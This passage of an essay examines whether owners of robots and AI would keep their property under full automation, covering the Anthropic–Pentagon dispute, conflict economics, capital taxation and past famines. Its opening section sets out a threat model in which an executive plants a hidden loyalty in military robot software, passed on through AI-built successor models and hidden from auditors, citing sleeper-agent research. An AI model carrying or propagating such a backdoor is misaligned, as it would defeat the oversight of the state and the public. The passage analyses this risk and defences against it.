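In the other route, the state builds the army instead of the owner. The government buys the robots, arms them, and pays for their electricity and repairs. If their software is secretly loyal to an executive at the company that developed it, he can take command with a single order. An inspector who counted robots in private warehouses would miss this, because these robots would be in army barracks, as expected.

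Researchers have built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In April 2025 Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that putting a secret loyalty into a leading model would have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. It expects both obstacles to weaken once AI systems do most of the work of developing AI. An executive could then tell his AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successor, with no other person involved. By the time an army tested the finished product, the developer might be the only organisation that understood it well enough to examine it.

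Hidden control is useless to the executive if the army never fields many fully autonomous robots. It is much less useful if the army buys from several independent developers, because his order would reach only some of the robots. But buying from several developers protects the state only if the other robots resist, since a small force can win when the rest of the army stays out of the fight, as Park's did in South Korea.

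Auditors could also defeat the plan if they had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and tools as good as the developer's. If every robot runs the same software, proving a hidden loyalty in one would expose it in all of them, an advantage that police don't have when they hunt for human conspirators.

Forethought also considers a coup by someone who hacks into the army's machines, which would not require a factory or a sale of robots. This is more plausible when many military systems share the same flaws, or when one small group has far better hacking AI than everyone else.

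### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the American government turned against Anthropic, a powerful AI company that makes the Claude models, and the episode gives some idea of how ready the government is to act. Anthropic had been working with the Department of Defense since the Biden administration. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name (Gruber, 2026).

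In negotiations with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. A speaker in a Hoover Institution discussion recounts that Anthropic agreed to drop many of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations.

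When the talks failed, the government went well beyond ending a contract. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. President Trump banned its products throughout the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with the company. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* observed that the designation, if rigorously enforced, could cut Anthropic off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, which might put the company out of business.

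In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbidding contractors to use it in their work for the department. The rest of the government may still buy Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

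The appeals court read the law as requiring only a reasonable fear of risk, whatever the supplier's motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

The majority's reasoning applies well to hidden control of military robots. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national-security tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found the fear reasonable because Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send it updates.

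If that reasoning stands, an army that distrusts the maker of its robots can stop buying them on the grounds that the maker still has power over the software. It does not have to prove that anyone has planted a secret loyalty in the robots. But the law covers only what the government buys, so it gives officials no power over a fleet that a company builds and keeps for itself.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

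Negotiation has achieved less than optimists hoped. Soon after the designation, Noahpinion reported that talks had resumed and would probably end in an agreement. But in November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The export order of June 2026

The Commerce Department moved much faster than the courts. On Friday 12 June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Late that night the company disabled both models for everyone. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reported that Fable had gone on general release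 only that week, and called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict the most advanced models.

The government did not publish the order, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Anthropic suggested that the order might rest on a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a statutory process, according to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the end of an 18-day standoff.

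The June order is better evidence than the Pentagon's designations of how quickly a government can act. Officials acted within days of a product's release, without first going to court, and took two of the world's most advanced AI systems out of use in an evening. A government that could do the same to a robot fleet might stop it before its owner finished arming it.

Anthropic switched the models off itself, obeying a letter from the government although it disagreed. A letter would also work on a robot owner who had not yet decided to rebel, or whose engineers would refuse to defy it. An owner in the middle of a coup would ignore it, so the government would need its own way to disable his machines. The order also restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic in control of them.

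### Ben Thompson's nuclear comparison

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought such a clash was inevitable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Thompson took the comparison literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, he wrote in a passage Gruber quotes, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. Thompson granted that today's AI was nowhere near powerful enough to rival the military, but if it was heading that way, he saw only two options. Either Anthropic would let Congress and the President decide how its models are used, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

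Thompson meant this as a description of how power works, not as an endorsement of the Pentagon's conduct, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026). But the journalist Nilay Patel called it a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as an argument against letting the heads of defence contractors set defence policy.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the investor Erik Torenberg (2026) imagines a 1945 in which a fast-food and weapons company has invented the atomic bomb. The company offers to sell President Truman a bomb that disarms itself over any populated area, while keeping its own arsenal without that limit. Torenberg admits that the right response isn't obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to the government taking control has to explain why somebody else deserves that power.

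Noah Smith also sided with Thompson. In his 2014 piece, no government stood in the way of the Robot Lords. He later argued on his blog, Noahpinion, that a state which lets a private militia grow strong enough to defeat it can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. He thought it unreasonable to expect any state not to try to seize control of the most advanced AI once it seemed likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. If a state tried and failed, he expected the AI companies' leaders to become warlords and governments to become their subordinates. Smith's two pieces are more consistent than they first appear, because the Robot Lords could emerge when a government tries to seize control too late.

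Dean Ball's criticism is harder for Thompson to answer than Patel's. Ball had been a White House adviser on AI under Trump and the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution. In an essay that Noahpinion quotes at length, he agrees that the military probably should not accept a private company's policy limits, though he notes that the Biden and Trump administrations both did. He thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and announce that such limits were unacceptable. By threatening to ruin Anthropic instead, the government told every investor to accept its terms or lose their business. Ball sees no difference in principle between that and saying that private property does not exist.

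Thompson and Ball could both be right, because Thompson asks what a state will do to a company that might rival its army, and Ball asks what a state may fairly do to a supplier that turns down a contract. Ball's objection would not protect a company that could actually defeat the army. But Thompson's comparison does not explain why the government had to threaten a company that, by his own account, could not do so.

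The history of nuclear weapons supports a milder claim than Thompson's: the US government lets private companies make its most destructive weapons as long as it owns and commands them. It never had to destroy a private bomb maker, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissile material government property before any company could build a business on owning it. Private contractors have since run the plants that make American warheads, but the government owns the plants and the warheads and decides what happens to them. With AI, the government is trying to assert command over something that companies already own. It would be in the same position with a large, privately owned fleet of general-purpose robots.

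Eight months after Thompson wrote, neither of his options had happened. Anthropic had kept its two restrictions, and on 19 November it went public, valued at almost $2 trillion. Thompson could reply that AI had not yet become powerful enough to force the choice. The Pentagon's supporters are already preparing that argument. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI when urging the court not to rehear the case.

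### From contract terms to armies

In their dispute with Anthropic, American officials proved willing to confront a very rich technology company, which counts against the idea that money alone would keep a government away. But the dispute is weak evidence about private armies. Officials did not have to detect anything, because Anthropic put its restrictions in a contract and defended them in public. The company was trying to keep its software out of autonomous weapons, not to acquire such weapons. It responded with lawsuits, and officials could be sure that it would not use force. The Pentagon's main penalty was to take away military business, which would matter little to an owner whose robots already gave him what he wanted.

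The government's motives weaken the evidence further. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no articulable reason to think it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A government that acts against a company for criticising it may overlook a more dangerous owner who flatters it.

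The Pentagon could also risk this dispute because it had another supplier. It relied on Claude enough to use it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, but Noahpinion reports that it switched to OpenAI. An army that ran most of its robots on one company's software could not switch so easily.

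## What ownership of machines rests on

When the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, the company had to ask a court, another part of the government, for help. Judge Lin's order protected the company only because officials obeyed it.

Step 4 of the argument, that owners' titles depend on the state, generalises from cases like this. It leaves out the other things that protect property. Most people leave a neighbour's car alone without thinking about the police. Locks stop some of those who wouldn't, and a stolen robot is of little use to a thief without its password. A government also needs the food and electricity that the machines produce, which limits how freely it can threaten their owners. But when two people claim the same factory and neither will give way, locks and respect for other people's property do not settle who gets it.

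### Owners also depend on goodwill

A participant in dr_s's thread said that 99.9% of what capitalists own is only title, and concluded that they too rely on the butcher's benevolence. Capitalists can pay for guards, but the guards have no better reason to obey them than subjects have to obey a king.

The 99.9% figure is not literal, but the point is sound. A pensioner's shares in a Taiwanese chip factory are an entry in a broker's computer, and a fence round the factory would not protect her claim. The broker honours it because a regulator would otherwise punish him, the company pays the dividend because a court could make it pay, and the court expects the police to carry out its orders.

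dr_s replied that kings depended on trust too, and that Charles I and Louis XVI lost their heads after they had lost it. Once nobody needed ordinary people, dr_s thought, today's institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but officials and owners would gradually discover what they could get away with.

The other participant doubted that usefulness decides who keeps power. If it did, they argued, a workers' revolution would be inevitable, because workers run the factories while owners only hold pieces of paper. This objection weakens dr_s's forecast, but it does little to show that owners are safe. Once machines do the work, an owner is no more useful than anybody else. If the law broke down, someone with more force could take his machines, and production would continue without him.

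### Fighting over an asset worth 100

Economists usually assume that property is secure and that keeping it secure costs nothing. A few have dropped that assumption and treat fighting, like production, as a use of resources. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) surveys their models. In one of the simplest, two people want the same asset and there is no state to settle the dispute. Each person buys force, and has a chance of getting the asset equal to their share of the total force.

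Suppose the asset is worth 100 and each unit of force costs 1. If the owner and a rival buy 25 units each, each has a 50% chance of getting the asset. That chance is worth 50, so each nets 25 after paying for his force. Neither can do better by changing only his own purchase. If the owner buys 30 units, for example, his chance rises to 30/55, or about 54.5%, but he nets only about 24.5. Both would do better if they disarmed and took 50 each, but either could then seize the whole asset with one unit of force.

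Now a state offers to protect the owner in return for a tax. He nets 25 by fighting, so he is better off under the state at any tax below 75%.

Robots could change this by making force cheaper for the owner than for his rival. Let the owner buy *x* units at a cost of *c* each, while the rival buys *y* units at 1 each. Their expected gains are:

Owner: 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*

Rival: 100*y*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*

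Each side adds force until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings. For the owner this happens when 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*, and for the rival when 100*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives *y* = *cx*, and putting that into the second gives *x* = 100/(1 + *c*)². The owner keeps the asset with a chance of 1/(1 + *c*) and spends *cx*, so he nets

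100/(1 + *c*) − 100*c*/(1 + *c*)² = 100/(1 + *c*)²

He therefore prefers a protecting state as long as the tax rate is below 1 − 1/(1 + *c*)², where *c* is the cost of his force relative to his rival's. If *c* is 1/4, he buys 64 units of force for 16, keeps the asset 80% of the time and nets 64. The highest tax he will accept is then 36%, down from 75% when their costs are equal.

| Cost of the owner's force, relative to the rival's | Chance of keeping the asset | Owner spends | Owner nets | Highest tax he prefers to fighting |
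|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 20% | 16 | 4 | 96% |
| The same | 50% | 25 | 25 | 75% |
| A quarter | 80% | 16 | 64 | 36% |
| A tenth | 91% | 8 | 83 | 17% |

Cheap private force weakens the state's power to tax, because an owner who can protect himself has less reason to pay the state to do it. A ban on private armies makes private force expensive and risky, which gives the owner more reason to pay the state for protection. A government that keeps armed robots out of private hands therefore also protects its revenue.

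Only the relative cost of robots matters. If robots became four times cheaper for both sides, *c* would still be 1. Each side would buy 100 units instead of 25, spend the same 25, and have the same chance as before. The owner gains only if he gets robots more cheaply than the people who want his property do, which is likely if those people are poor and he owns the robot factory.

Owners can also move down the table by making their machines harder to seize or less useful to a thief. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons from fortifications and ask when defences are good enough that nobody buys offensive weapons and property is fully secure. In the same contest, if the owner's walls give him an 80% chance of beating an equal force, he nets 64, as if his force had cost a quarter as much. If a password meant that a thief could get only 10 out of a machine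 worth 100 to its owner, the owner would net about 83. So guard machines and locked software, which pose no threat to a government, could still make owners less interested in its protection.

Private robot armies would not necessarily let an owner refuse to pay taxes. The example compares life under a state with life without one, and most owners cannot choose to live without one. A government with overwhelming force can collect more than 36% from an owner who would rather defend himself. The 36% limit matters only if he can also resist the government or move his machines out of its reach.

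The example also doesn't show that a state will stop at a tax rate the owner prefers. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that a ruler who has beaten every rival may find it hard to commit to moderate taxes. They argue that modern states have partly solved this problem because people take their disputes to courts, legislatures and voters instead of arming. An owner who gives up his weapons therefore relies on those institutions as well as on the police.

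High productivity may not help him either. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that, other things being equal, a side has less power the more productive its resources are. Suppose two sides each have 100 units of resources. Either side can turn a unit into one weapon, or the first side can turn it into four goods and the second into one. The first side gives up more goods for each weapon, so by the formulas in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey it puts 42 units into weapons while the second side puts in 83. Total output falls from 500 goods to 250, and the less productive side wins it two times out of three.

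The example does not show that the unemployed would have an advantage, even though they give up no wages when they fight, because its second side starts with as many resources as the first. People who have sold everything to buy food have none. All these figures show only the direction of effects, not their size. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons translate into victories.

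### Yglesias, Caplan and the robots' surplus

Before Noah Smith wrote about Robot Lords, economists and journalists were already arguing about whether machine owners would share. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), summed up a conversation with Robin Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon expected ever greater plenty, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold most people at subsistence. Caplan and Hanson agreed that intelligent machines would push wages down to subsistence for both humans and robots. Caplan thought humans would still live well because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

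A reader objected that most humans don't own vast numbers of anything. In ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote that Karl Marx had forecast plenty for the owners of capital and subsistence for workers. The forecast had been wrong for about 150 years, he wrote, but it could still come true, and then Marx's remedy would be the right one. He added that if the robots were mere machines, dividing their output peacefully should be easy, and life would be like *Star Trek*.

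Caplan replied in the Econlib post *Robots of the Future* that he was baffled Yglesias thought a transition to socialism would be easy. He argued that the machines would have human owners, and that rich people rarely accept such a transition without resisting. At first they would invest less, consume more and move their capital abroad. Later they would direct their robots to find ways to beat the system instead of ways to raise productivity. If the transition went far enough, they might reprogram the robots for civil war, and humans would die in it even if robots did all the killing.

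He preferred charity. He argued that in such a productive world, even a token holding of land or shares would make a person rich by the standards of 2011. Slight generosity from the better-off would be enough to look after everyone else, and governments could abolish the welfare state as obsolete.

Caplan is right that Yglesias left out the owners. But if a token amount is enough to make everyone rich, a token tax would raise that amount, and few owners would start a civil war over it. In the worked example, the owner whose force costs a quarter as much as his rival's would still rather let a state take a third of his asset than fight for all of it. Charity would cost him at least as much as a tax that raised the same sum, and the recipients would have no legal right to the money.

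The civil war also requires owners to command machines that can fight, and a government could prevent this by denying them sole control of weapons and software updates. Caplan's other warnings do not depend on robots, since people with money have always been able to spend it instead of investing it.

### Taxing a title, taking it and losing it

A government can share out the robots' output without expropriating anyone, though Yglesias called his remedy socialism and Caplan called it expropriation. It can tax the owner, taking part of what his machines earn or are worth while leaving him the title. The United States taxed the highest incomes at 91% for much of the 1950s, and the people who paid that rate still owned their factories.

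A government that expropriates an owner transfers his title to itself or to someone else. In 1947 Britain nationalised its coal mines and compensated the owners with government stock. The Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation.

An owner's title gives no protection if no one will reliably enforce it, even when the deeds are in order. When Somalia's government fell in January 1991, militias moved into houses and farms, and owners who still had their papers had no court to enforce their claims.

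Expropriation requires a strong state, because a government that takes a mine from one owner and gives it to another has to enforce the new title. It usually goes on enforcing everyone else's titles too, and an owner whose factory it nationalises can at least petition it for compensation. If the state collapses, it enforces no one's title, and owners have no government to petition.

A tax on capital can come close to expropriation, but the rate at which it does so depends on what the machines earn. A yearly tax of 5% takes the whole return on capital that earns 5%. If robots could earn 50% a year, a fortune of 100 would grow to 150, the tax would take 7.5, and the owner would end the year 42.5% richer. Governments in a fast-growing automated economy might therefore raise enormous sums while the rich continued to grow richer.

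A government can tax a robot fleet's owner by collecting money, but to expropriate the fleet it also needs the passwords and control of the updates. Without them, the former owner would still control machines that the government legally owned.

### When capital no longer needs workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed taxation as the remedy for inequality. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that inequality grows from one generation to the next unless something interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

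Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each extra hammer earned less and the workers who used them earned more. Capital's share of national income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. But if robots can do all the work, extra capital stays useful without extra workers, and the share of income that goes to the robots' owners approaches 100% as robots multiply.

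Wealth is already far more unequal than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares, and the poorest half have about half their wealth in housing, which would do little to help produce robots. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

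Wealth gaps would keep widening if some owners kept saving more or earning more. If two people started with equal fortunes, and one fortune grew by 20% a year and the other by 10%, the first person would be more than 75 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect differences like this to persist, partly because large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start, or to their most patient heirs.

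So they want a high, progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. They accept that it would slow growth, but they think the case for letting people keep what they earn would be weaker than it is now, since nobody would need rewarding for hard work. They also want to spread ownership of the machines, which they think would help people without much wealth keep some political power.

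Other economists doubt that labour's share of income will fall to zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that this would happen only in extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep earning enough to attract new investment however much of it there already is. The second condition is hard to meet because fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, and investors have to earn back that loss. Capital's share might instead rise to 60% or 80% and stop there.

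If it did stop there, a capital tax could hurt the people it was meant to help. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. If a government takes half of all returns, savers will pay only for machines that earn at least 10% before tax, so companies will have fewer machines. As long as workers still use machines to do their jobs, fewer machines mean lower wages.

Albrecht's objection bears on step 1 of the argument more than on step 4. If labour kept even a fifth of a much larger output, most people might live on their wages, and owners would face less pressure to share. Restrepo agrees with Trammell and Patel about labour's share of output. In his model of wages after AGI, which supports step 1, that share converges to zero.

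Trammell and Patel worry most that capital will leave the countries that tax it. An owner can escape a tax without moving his existing factories by building new ones abroad. If an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts everything new into the one with lower taxes, he will have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so owners could build them almost anywhere, including in international waters and space. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need strong international cooperation, and that a country that attracted enough capital might become too powerful for the others to punish.

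An owner who leaves a state still needs protection. If he builds a robot factory on a ship and registers it in some country, that country can tax it. If he registers it nowhere, he has no police to call and must defend it himself, as in the contest with no state. Leaving every state therefore makes sense only for someone who can defend his property cheaply, which connects tax havens to private armies more closely than Trammell and Patel do. Most owners would move to another state instead, and governments risk competing to offer protection at the lowest price.

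*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* is more pessimistic about politics. It argues that AI that replaces labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched, and give society less incentive to care about people. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He thinks governments may well step in, perhaps by demanding that AI systems obey them over the companies that built them, in which case democratic rules would still apply. Voters who reject wealth taxes today, while growth still depends on capitalists, might be more willing to tax plutocrats who are immortal and have no jobs.

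### Whether titles would survive

Tax plans depend on there being property titles to tax. Within days of Trammell and Patel's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the assumption that such titles will last in *Dos Capital*. He listed the premises their conclusion needs, including some they had left unstated, and agreed that it follows from them by basic maths. One of the unstated premises is that people will respect private property claims forever and at any scale, up to the ownership of whole galaxies. He found this odd in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth, which he regards as the "nice" way of not respecting private property.

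Zvi collected similar complaints. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared holding a legal title in a world of superhuman AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Ben Thompson, who compared Anthropic to a private maker of nuclear weapons, found it implausible that AI this capable would still obey humans and the property law of 2025. If it did, and brought abundance, he expected people's understanding of property to change considerably.

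The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made the most careful version of the complaint in February 2026, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which names Trammell's essay among its targets. Most economic models start from secure property rights. Kulveit writes that in practice a property right often means a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row matters only if the state holds a monopoly on violence, can notice violations and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. Assuming stable property therefore means assuming a good deal about who governs. The participant in dr_s's thread took almost the same view of title but used it to argue that owners are no stronger than governments, while Kulveit uses it to argue that economists' forecasts are unreliable.

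These critics are worried about two different events. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that obeys no human, in which case it hardly matters whether Americans tax capital at 2% or 90%. Others worry that machines will stay obedient but power will shift from some people to others. The post *On owning galaxies* makes both arguments and gives two examples of the second. The Aztecs were rich but had weaker weapons than the Spanish, who took their gold. And a chief executive whose AI served him personally would probably not resign just because the board had the legal right to dismiss him.

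In the comments, Alexander argued that property titles could survive, though he considered this only one possibility among several. He expects that, if all goes well, AI systems will follow a published specification that tells them to serve users and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted them to serve him alone would have to replace his safety staff and spend months retraining the company's main models without anyone informing the government. Alexander added that the people in charge would mostly be rich and would have good reason to preserve the value of money. He also thought a communist revolution would be hard to organise during the transition, for the usual reasons. Another commenter replied that new elites have often used new technology to push out old ones, as industrialists did with the landed aristocracy.

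History gives Alexander some support, because governments have their own reason to respect property titles. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, which mainly proposes that AI systems should own property, asks why the other 49 American states don't confiscate Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could easily win a war against Alaska or amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights. He thinks they refrain mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in everyone's property and wreck the economy. His example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned the peasants' crops. By 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of what it had before the First World War, though the civil war was also to blame.

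That deterrent might weaken as machines took over the work. Russian peasants sowed less because they expected the state to take the surplus. A robot farm would sow just as much after the government seized it, provided the government controlled the software. Private investors would still stop building new robot farms, but a government with its own machines and AI planners could build them itself. Zvi warns that the robots might produce as much as before but for different ends, since somebody else would choose the goals. Officials might choose badly, but the threat of an immediate collapse in output, which has protected owners from their governments, would be less credible.

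An owner's prospects also depend on whether he controls the machines or only holds title to them. In an orderly nationalisation, a shareholder might receive compensation, and the executives who run the machines might lose their jobs. If titles were no longer enforced, the shareholder would have only a database entry, while an executive with the passwords would still have the machines for as long as he could defend them. The pensioner with her Taiwanese shares should fear that executive more than the tax office. She needs a state strong enough to make him obey the company's board, even though a state that strong can also tax her dividends.

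## Whether a state would enforce ownership against starving people

A state strong enough to make an executive obey his shareholders could also keep hungry people off a robot farm. According to step 5 of the argument, it would not do so if the result were mass starvation and revolt. Past famines provide a way to check this, because people have often starved within reach of food that someone else lawfully owned.

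### How people starve beside food

The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, explains famine by how each person gets food. Everyone starts with an endowment, which is whatever he owns, including his ability to work. He can turn it into other goods by trading or producing, and his entitlement is the set of all combinations of goods he could lawfully end up with. He starves if none of those combinations contains enough food. "Entitlement" describes what he can legally have, whether or not he deserves more.

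A person can lose his entitlement to food by losing part of his endowment, as when a farmer loses his land or a labourer falls ill. He can also keep everything he had and find that it buys less, because his wages have fallen or food prices have risen. Either can happen even if the country has as much food as before. Sen (1981) wrote in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* that famine deaths can reflect "legality with a vengeance". He found no significant fall in food per head in the Ethiopian famine of 1973 or the Bangladesh famine of 1974.

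Earlier economists understood this too. In an undelivered 1822 speech to Parliament, David Ricardo argued that the Irish could be starving even while their farmers complained of a glut, which another member had denied. Irish wages were just high enough to buy potatoes, so when the potatoes failed, labourers could not afford corn. Adam Smith described a country where the demand for labour shrinks every year. People from the better trades crowd into the worst ones and push wages down, until many can find no work and must beg, steal or starve.

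A labourer could starve in an automated country even as it got richer, just as he could in the declining country Adam Smith described. Suppose he can work ten hours a day and a day's food costs $5. At $2 an hour he earns $20 and can eat. If machines push his wage down to ten cents an hour, he earns $1 and can't buy enough food, although he is as strong and skilled as before. He could still eat if machines also cut the price of a day's food to 50 cents. His survival therefore depends on his wage relative to the price of food, and producing food takes land and energy, which may not get cheaper as fast as robots do.

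Sen distinguishes slump famines from boom famines. In the slump famine of 1973 in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, drought ruined so many peasants that they could not afford food. Prices rose only moderately, and some food left the province for places where people could pay. In the boom famine of 1943 in Bengal, war spending raised incomes in Calcutta, and city buyers outbid rural labourers. An automated economy could combine the two if workers' incomes collapsed while owners spent more and more on land and energy.

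Officials might get little warning of a famine. Food prices can stay fairly flat in a slump famine, and total output in an automated economy might be at a record high. Sen uses "Malthusian optimism" to mean the belief that nobody need worry while food output keeps up with population. He thinks this belief has contributed to millions of deaths by delaying relief.

Sen notes that a person's lawful ways of getting food include claims on the government. A pension, for example, can replace a wage. People who can no longer sell their labour could therefore be as safe as people with jobs, provided that a government gives them such a claim and keeps honouring it.

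### Ireland in the 1840s

About 8.5 million people lived in Ireland in 1845, and around 3 million of them ate little but potatoes. That autumn a blight destroyed between a third and a half of the crop, and in 1846 it took nearly all of it. The 1847 crop was mostly healthy but very small because people had planted few potatoes. The blight came back in 1848. By the early 1850s about a million people had died and more than a million had left.

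Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, then the richest country in Europe. Sir Robert Peel's government bought £100,000 of American maize to sell cheaply. Lord John Russell's government, which replaced it in the summer of 1846, refused to ban food exports or compete with merchants, and soldiers escorted grain carts past hungry people to the ports. Russell's government did employ about 700,000 people on public works in March 1847, and that summer soup kitchens fed about 3 million people a day, which showed that the state could feed the country. The government closed the kitchens within months and left Irish ratepayers to fund most later relief.

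A clause in the 1847 relief law denied help to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre, so many families had to surrender their land to eat. Landlords also evicted tenants who could not pay. Police recorded about 250,000 people losing their homes permanently between 1849 and 1854.

Historians disagree about how much the exports mattered. Christine Kinealy emphasises how much food left Ireland, including butter, livestock and grain. Many economic historians reply that the potato failure was too large for an export ban to make up for. In 1846 Ireland exported a little under 300,000 tons of grain. A ton of grain has about as many calories as four tons of potatoes, so those exports could have replaced about 1.2 million tons of potatoes, roughly a tenth of what the blight destroyed that year. In 1847 Ireland imported several times as much grain as it exported, but most of those imports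 arrived after the winter of 1846–47, when replacing even a tenth of the lost potatoes would have kept many people alive.

Both sides can agree that the British government kept enforcing property rights during the Irish famine while a million people died. It could have afforded more relief. The Treasury spent about £8 million, partly as loans. That was less than half of one per cent of British national income over five years. In the 1830s Parliament had spent £20 million to compensate slave owners.

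Starving people in Ireland did not overthrow the government either. The only rising of the famine years, in July 1848, ended after rebels besieged some policemen in a farmhouse in County Tipperary. Many of the starving were too weak to fight, and others spent what money they had on a passage to America. Step 5 assumes instead that people close to starvation will risk a revolt because they have little to lose.

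### Bengal in 1943

Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943–44, under British rule. Sen treated it as the standard case of people starving without a large fall in the food supply. He argued that Bengal had enough rice for everybody, but that wartime speculation turned a small shortfall into a disastrous shortage on the market.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, thinks that Bengal was short of rice. British and Bengali officials at first blamed hoarders, and searched for them in the summer of 1943. In Calcutta and Howrah, 2,850 officers inspected 250,000 homes and businesses in two days. The searches in the rural districts found about 300,000 tons of rice, hardly any of it surplus. Bengal needed at least 9 million tons a year, so this was about 12 days' supply. Prices also suggest that merchants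 weren't holding huge stocks. If they had been, they would have sold them once the next harvest came in, and rice should have become much cheaper in early 1944 than it did.

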